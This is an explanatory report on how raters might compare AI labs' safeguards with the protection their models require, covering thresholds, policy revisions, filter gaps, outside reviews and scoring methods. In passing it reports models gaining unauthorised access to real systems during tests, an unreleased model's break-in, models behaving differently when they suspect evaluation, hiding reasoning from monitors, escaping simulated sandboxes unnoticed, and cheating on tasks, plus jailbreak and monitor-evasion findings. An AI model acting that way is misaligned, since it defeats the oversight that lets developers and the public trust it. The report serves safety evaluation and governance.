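A rater could treat the recommendation column as the protection required and the plan column as the protection promised. By Anthropic's own standard, any model that passes the threshold for new weapons would then have too little protection, unless the company does more than it has promised. Few companies state so clearly what they think safety requires, and a score based on such statements would penalise Anthropic for its candour if other companies kept their standards low.

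The recommendations also call for arguments instead of particular safeguards. Earlier versions of the policy listed controls for each safety level, which Anthropic came to see as too rigid for future models. An argument can cover new attacks and defences, but it is harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

European rules require companies to set thresholds but don't specify where. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1, as reproduced by METR, requires companies that sign to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what their models can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. California's SB 53 similarly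 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. Under both sets of rules, a regulator can object if a company has no thresholds, but the company makes the first decision about how much capability is too much.

### What OpenAI did when Astra became Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Under its framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

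Astra arrived before the update. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. It paused any internal work that used Astra without meeting stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

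By then OpenAI was also dealing with a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If staff can't establish that a top-priority alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

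Further tests settled the question of capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests with experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

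Astra's position in biology was less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with experts on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On a test about fixing virology experiments, OpenAI set the warning level at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 56%, or 63% if its refusals count as correct answers. It exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, but noted that trials with people in real laboratories might change that conclusion. OpenAI judged Astra to be below High for AI self-improvement. Test scores are only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training could improve them. A lab that puts little effort into testing will therefore set its own requirement too low.

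Because of the Critical threshold, OpenAI delayed an important product, moved work to more secure systems and paid for a great deal of monitoring. But it didn't halt all development of Astra, since some training continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. Whether that followed the framework depends on when OpenAI had "specified" safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 1 September it set out two aims: to prevent attackers from using Astra to cause severe harm, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. Neither aim includes a limit on how often the safeguards may fail.

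Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to identify how effective each safeguard must be. In September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its announcement didn't give the rate that a Critical model needs. Readers could see that the protection had improved, but had to take OpenAI's word that it was enough. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs.

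### When labs rewrite their own requirements

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

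Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when a lab has a lot to lose by stopping. Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute reviewer, complained of this kind of retreat from a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see all such promises as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

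Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's experience with Astra also weakens the argument a little, because the company paused some of its most important training for two weeks and still released the model less than four weeks after first raising the alarm. But OpenAI had a clear list of repairs to make. Anthropic is more worried about a long pause, in which a lab waits for safeguards that nobody knows how to build, and OpenAI's two-week pause is poor evidence about that.

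Anthropic did keep some commitments about pausing, but they depend on its rivals. They concern models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.

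Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which seems the most likely case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But its policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must state the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to admit when that risk is significant, even if it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. So Anthropic must still report whether it meets the requirement, though it no longer promises to act on it. This reassures the public less than the promise did, but it may be enough for a rater.

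Anthropic has also made smaller revisions that attracted less attention. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research so that a model doesn't cross it if progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic thinks progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend may well continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch progress that speeds up further progress.

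Both explanations are reasonable, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive mattered. A company usually learns that a threshold is badly worded when a model gets close to it, which is also when the company has most to gain from moving it. Under a requirement-based score, a lab can reduce its shortfall by lowering the requirement as well as by improving its safeguards. A rater who relies on a lab's own thresholds should therefore also score the lab against the previous version of those thresholds. This would favour a lab that tightens its rules, as Google DeepMind did with Security Level 2+.

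### Lower standards when rivals have them

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks considered competitors' models explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta, for example, reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from another company could keep Meta's below that level. Google DeepMind may adjust its security if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

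OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards on three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, with evidence to support this.

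The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. The argument is strongest when the other model has open weights. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, protecting a company's own weights from theft protects a trade secret more than the public. Williams and colleagues note that the EU Code seems to let companies make this comparison with open models when they set their security, but is less clear about other safeguards.

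The argument is weaker when the rival's model is closed, because a company has to know how capable that model is and how well its maker protects it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them, and it would know much less about a rival's model. Labs also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's protection may look weaker than it is.

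Even an accurate comparison can mislead. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model adds to the damage instead of replacing it. An attacker may also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone. Small increases can also accumulate. If six companies in turn each dismiss a 10% rise in total risk as too small to matter, the total rises by 77%.

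Other industries compare risks, but usually against the better performers. Under a European principle for transport, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

A fixed baseline avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases something dangerous. The competitor clause in OpenAI's framework partly undoes this, because the model still crosses the threshold but may need weaker safeguards.

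### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Without a risk tolerance, nobody can show that a threshold is in the right place. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't state an acceptable probability, promising only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A 1% yearly chance of such harm and a 0.001% chance could both fit that wording, and the second would require safeguards a thousand times more effective. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set a tolerance that included a probability.

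The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should likewise set a tolerance for AI risk through a democratic process, and that developers should state their own until then. The public bears most of the risk, so it has a good claim to decide how much is acceptable. But such a tolerance would be hard to apply in practice. Aviation regulators can check their figure against decades of flights and tested components, while a regulator that set a limit of a 1% annual chance of an AI catastrophe would have no comparable way to tell whether a lab exceeded it.

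Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has proposed that all labs adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal would start with how well people can monitor a model, but it doesn't specify the threshold or what a lab would have to do before crossing it. Labs with common thresholds could not use rivals' lower ones as an excuse, but they could still set the thresholds too low if they agreed on them among themselves.

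Another reason not to let each lab set its own risk tolerance is that the risks accumulate across labs. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If ten labs each allow themselves a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each lab would have to stay at about 0.1%, and every new lab that reached the frontier would reduce the others' share.

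## Checking whether safeguards meet the requirement

To check whether a lab's safeguards are strong enough, a rater needs to know what a model can do without them and how well they hold up under attack. Labs publish some of this evidence about misuse but much less about security. Outside reviewers examined several of the labs' risk assessments in 2026. One reviewer, METR, agreed with two of Anthropic's conclusions but thought some of the evidence was too weak to support them.

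### Testing with and without safeguards

The test without safeguards uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and it shows how much protection the model needs. The lab may have to build this version specially, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. Bowen and colleagues argue that the results matter even if the public never uses that version. Attackers may get past refusals with a jailbreak, train them away or steal the weights, which would give them something close to the model's full abilities.

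The test with safeguards shows how often people who try hard can still get dangerous help. Nobody can try every attack, so the result is only a minimum for the harm an attacker could do. The capability test also gives only a minimum for what the model can do. Both underestimates make a model look safer than it is, so a measured shortfall in its safeguards is more likely to be too small than too large.

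Bowen and colleagues set out four combinations of results:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous abilities | Often complies | May be safe now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | May be safe behind an interface the company controls, if the weights are secure |
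| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Readers need a company's capability results to tell whether a model that often complies with harmful requests could do serious harm, and its refusal rates to tell whether its filters work.

Few companies published test results both with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven models and described both kinds of result only for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and reported no tests with safeguards on. Google had reported tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on but none with them off. Meta offered one sentence on the subject for Llama 3.1, Alibaba gave basic refusal results for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1. OpenAI had not yet published details for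 Deep Research.

The same researchers ran a small demonstration on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%.

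The researchers chose their cut-offs for danger arbitrarily, and answering chemistry questions is a long way from making a weapon. Still, o1 and GPT-4o came from the same company, with the same safety framework and staff, so a score based on the company's policies would not have shown the difference between them.

Testing a model without safeguards also carries risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A contractor's test environment had mistakenly let them reach the internet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that models had such unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old tests. A rater who asks for evidence from tests without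 safeguards should also ask how the lab contains the model during them.

### Four companies that relied on their safeguards

Until spring 2025, the leading companies said their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, so the strength of their safeguards mattered less. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They then had to show their safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman reviewed their evidence in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

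Each company had to stop extremists from getting dangerous help through its products and from stealing its models' weights. Stein-Perlman set the security requirement at RAND's SL3, which is enough to keep out organised criminals.

| Company | Evidence on misuse | Claim about security | Stein-Perlman's verdict on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outline of its filters and decent evidence that they are robust | Protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups | Adequate if true, but it excludes too many insiders |
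| OpenAI | A similar outline, with somewhat less evidence | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information about its filters | Meets SL2 | Credible, but too low |
| xAI | Says that it has filters, and that its models answer at most 1% of harmful requests without them | Protected against a motivated non-state attacker | Very implausible |

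If SL3 is the requirement, Google DeepMind was a level short by its own account and OpenAI was probably almost a level short. Anthropic had no shortfall if its claim was true. Stein-Perlman doubted the claim, because a company vulnerable to many of its own staff is also vulnerable to anyone who can hack one of them. He thought xAI's claim was implausible, partly because even Google didn't claim to be that secure.

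He was more positive about the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters seemed adequate when switched on, though neither company had made a complete case for safety. He doubted xAI's figures because its model answered direct requests about a chemical weapon, but said the company might have designed narrow filters that worked well for the dangers it had in mind.

Much of this rests on Stein-Perlman's judgement. OpenAI's security level is a guess, and a critic could reasonably set the requirement above or below SL3. He also considered misuse through a company's own products a fairly small part of the total risk, and was more worried about future models being stolen or acting against their developers. But his method is useful because he states a required level and compares each company with it, so a reader who disagrees can change the level and see which verdicts still hold.

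He also raised a question that he couldn't answer from public documents, which was whether the companies kept their filters on all the time.

### Anthropic's filters were not always on

Anthropic answered that question in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology filters had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic skills. Anthropic also hadn't sent the conversations to any of its usual reviews.

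Anthropic then had a model search every message sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but that having found one gap, it should consider it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about. It also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

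Stein-Perlman had therefore been right to say only that the filters seemed adequate when they were switched on. No test of the public product would have found the gap. A rater would have needed a list of every way to access the model and evidence that the filters covered each one. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the problem, and The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable. A scorecard that only marked Anthropic down for the failure would discourage other labs from looking for similar problems.

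Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic sells the model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Version 5.2 is sold the same way (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A rater has to score each form separately, because Fable relies mainly on filters to prevent misuse and Mythos relies mainly on vetting.

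Changes to Fable's filters are harder to judge. When a filter detects a forbidden biology request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology. These filters also catch harmless questions. In 2025 a reader of Stein-Perlman's review said one had apparently ended a chat about a fictional galactic empire. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the company removed only false alarms, protection is as strong as before. A rater can't tell this from the number of blocks and would need to know what share of harmful requests got through before and after the change.

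Testing a safeguard against one known attack gives little information about attacks that nobody has tried. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of a particular jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, which is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the known weakness. Broader tests are more informative. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack three generations of its biological weapons filters, and it has since built an automated system to attack them too.

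### The other three companies a year later

OpenAI still treats its strongest models as dangerous before it has proof. In February 2026 it put GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in its High category for biology and, for the first time, for cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold. This caution helps a rater because it removes a lab's temptation to test badly to keep a requirement low. OpenAI was also more specific about security when it announced its measures for Astra, but a list of measures doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

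On paper, Google DeepMind's move to Security Level 2+ closes most of the gap Stein-Perlman found. But the standard describes the security the company should have, and outsiders still need evidence that the company has it. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement, which matters if a test shows that a safeguard has failed.

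The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and saw no sign of a meaningful safety team. Since the index can't measure weight security, xAI's low grade isn't evidence for or against its claim that it can keep out a motivated non-state attacker. xAI should have to supply the evidence, since it made the claim.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

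Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the report's arguments weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

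METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any major field after its release.

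A rating that recorded only whether outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic would give it full marks for both reviews. A better rating would score the evidence separately from the conclusion, because the next model may be dangerous and a weak argument could lead to the same reassuring conclusion. Both reviews concern other risks, so neither shows whether Anthropic's biology filters work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise that assessed how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. As part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.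 METR concluded that current models, which usually write out their reasoning, would find it very hard to do the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 systems. When the UK government announced the report in December 2025, it said that testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. It also said that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

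Whether several hours is enough depends on the requirement. AISI's testers are specialists, so a novice might need far longer or give up. But a well-organised group could easily spare a day, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. A lab whose model needs protection only from novices might pass with this result, while a lab whose model would attract skilled groups should fail.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

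In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this classification required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Such a breach could bring a fine under California's SB 53.

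OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its internal experts and test results had given no evidence of that ability in this model. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose founder sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other on tests of independent work. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

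OpenAI's reading of the text may be right, but it handled the evidence inconsistently. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous. Yet it left out the safeguards for independence, even though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. If it had been as cautious about independence as it was about cybersecurity, the dispute over wording wouldn't have mattered.

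The case also shows that the size of a shortfall can depend on how a few words are interpreted. OpenAI's reading was that the model needed no extra protection, so it had no shortfall, while the Midas Project's reading was that an entire class of safeguards was missing. If the text is ambiguous, a rater should publish the result under both readings.

### Tests that come too late

Most outside tests take place shortly before a company releases a model, when its staff may already have used it for months. The delay matters little for misuse by the public, who don't yet have access, but during those months the model might sabotage research or someone might steal it. The Future of Life Institute has told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

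Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders normally test, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing for such a role itself, but METR's weeks inside Anthropic suggest that the access is worth having. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

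Some models never reach the stage at which outsiders usually test them. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company has no plans to release it and hasn't run its full set of pre-release tests on it. METR was reassured by the public's experience with Opus 4.6, but the public will have no such experience with Model 2.

Secrecy limits what readers can check. Labs have good reason not to publish details of their security, since attackers would read them too. But Anthropic also redacted from its report an entire incident involving its models' behaviour. It had given Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft of the report. Mythos 5 wrote that the incident was one of the most informative about alignment and argued for publishing a summary. Anthropic published that criticism, which is to its credit,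 though a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has the power to demand an outside review of the report but has not used it.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

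AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told about a monitor. A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave just as well without the suspicion. But if it behaves better under test, its safeguards look stronger than they are, and if it hides an ability, the requirement looks lower than it is. METR had already named this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

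Test awareness is probably less of a problem for filters against misuse, because a separate system does the blocking and can work the same way whether or not the main model detects that it is being tested. It most weakens evidence that a model won't act against its developers, because that evidence consists largely of how the model behaves.

Reading a model's reasoning also offers less protection than it used to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. No earlier model had managed problems that would take more than about six minutes. METR's reassurance about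 Anthropic's monitors depended on models having to write out their plans, so it may not hold for models like GPT-6 Astra.

AISI also measured how often models could leave a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the 45% figure is evidence of what the model can do when it tries, not of how often the product Anthropic sells would fail.

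### What Illinois's audits could add

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. An auditor with access to internal records could check much that raters now have to take on trust, including whether a lab's security meets its stated level, when staff began using a model and when they tested it, and whether filters cover contractors as well as customers. An auditor looking for such gaps at Anthropic in 2025 might have found the one on the contractor platforms months earlier.

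A gap that opens just after one audit could last almost a year, until the next audit, which is about as long as Anthropic's gap lasted. The audits also start in 2028, too late for the models that labs are releasing now.

The value of an audit will depend largely on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a lab follows its own framework, a lab with lenient thresholds could pass every year, and auditors would have to settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex by interpreting a sentence the company wrote. Auditors also can't measure what nobody knows how to measure. For example, they could confirm that a lab ran its tests honestly, but not whether the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

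## Turning required and actual safeguards into one score

A rater who has estimated how much protection a lab's models require, and how much the lab has, still has to combine the results for different dangers. The choice of method can change the ranking even when nobody disputes the estimates. The most capable lab may come last if the rater adds up the missing protection, but may overtake a rival if the rater scores each lab on the share of the required protection it has.

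### Three labs, three dangers

Company safety frameworks cover three kinds of risk, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*: misuse through a company's products, theft of model weights, and models that act against their developers. Suppose a rater grades protection against each on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the strongest). For weight security, levels 1 to 5 are RAND's security levels. The column for internal use covers safeguards on models that a lab's own staff use, since those models might sabotage the staff's work.

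Lab A is at the frontier. Labs B and C have weaker models that need equal protection. Each cell shows the level in force and the level required.

| Lab | Misuse | Weight security | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The rater can turn these nine pairs of numbers into a score in several ways.

| Measure | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
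|---|---|---|---|
| Input total (levels in force) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Total shortfall (levels missing) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the requirement met | 64% | 80% | 40% |
| Worst single shortfall | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Lab A leads on inputs because it has more protection than either rival in every column. But its models require 11 levels in all, while each rival's models require 5. Lab A comes last on total shortfall because it is missing 4 levels, while Lab C, which has done almost nothing, is missing 3.

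Lab A moves up to second when labs are scored on the share of required levels they have met, because it is missing 4 of its 11 required levels while Lab C is missing 3 of its 5. The share is useful for readers who want to know how close each lab is to meeting its own requirement. The total number of missing levels is better for those worried about how much protection the world's AI models lack. Lab B comes first on every requirement-based measure, although it has little more than half of Lab A's safeguards.

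Suppose Lab A then builds a model that can greatly speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman argues that the developer of such a model needs SL5, because if thieves could take the model immediately, the developer couldn't put safety first without risking being overtaken. Lab A's requirement for weight security therefore rises from 4 to 5. Its input total stays at 7, but its total shortfall rises to 5, its worst shortfall rises to 3, and its share met falls to 58% (7 out of 12). It now comes last on two measures but is still second on the share met.

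A rater who took the requirement from a lab's own plans might miss this change. Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies in 2025 and found that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, even for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost (*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*). Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its models against states.

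### Levels are not equal steps

Adding levels together assumes that every level is worth the same. Lab A and Lab C are both two levels short on weight security, but Lab A can't keep out organised criminals or the routine operations of the best state hackers, while Lab C can't even keep out amateurs.

If basic measures prevent the most harm, the rater might give 5 points for reaching level 1, another 4 for level 2, then 3, 2 and 1 for the next three levels. Under its original requirements, Lab A then has a shortfall of 10 points, while Lab B's is 4 and Lab C's is 13, so Lab C now has the largest. If the upper levels matter more, and the steps are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, Lab A's shortfall is 24, Lab C's is 5 and Lab B's is 2. The order of A and C therefore depends on how many points the rater gives each level, which a table of levels doesn't show.

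A rater can avoid the assumption by counting the areas in which each lab falls short, which gives three for Lab A, one for Lab B and two for Lab C. But this count gives a small gap the same weight as a huge one.

Failure rates, such as those Gray Swan publishes, are a better solution where they exist, because a percentage point is the same size anywhere on the scale. In November 2026, the safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon failed against 6.2% of attacks seeking help with biological weapons. If a rater decided that the safeguards on a model this capable should fail no more than 1% of the time, Neon's would be letting through about six times as many attacks as the rater allows.

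The same approach works with the risk reductions that engineers use in functional safety. If a model needs a 20-fold reduction and its safeguards stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, they provide a five-fold reduction, so the lab needs a further four-fold one. But nobody can calculate such a figure for weight security with any confidence, because no test includes thousands of attempts by spies to steal the same weights.

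Different tests also may not be comparable with each other, even if the steps within each one are equal. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on a test of how agents complete ordinary tasks. Adding that to the 6.2% for biological weapons would produce a number with no clear meaning, because cheating at an ordinary task and helping to make a pathogen are very different failures.

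### Ratios and spare protection

Shares also have the problem that they depend on where the scale starts. If the rater relabels the levels from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, every lab's shortfall stays the same, but Lab C's share of its requirement jumps from 40% to 63%, while Lab A's rises only from 64% to 71%. Lab C appears to have almost caught up because of a change in numbering. A percentage makes sense only if zero on the scale means no protection, and "no security" is hard to define for a company that has even basic protections such as locked doors.

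A ratio is also undefined when a model requires no safeguards, because the rater would be dividing by zero. Differences avoid both problems. But a difference of one level doesn't show whether the requirement was level two or level five, so readers need to see the requirement as well as the gap.

Ratios can work well when both quantities have natural units. Bank supervisors, for example, divide a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets. AI raters don't yet have such a unit for safeguards.

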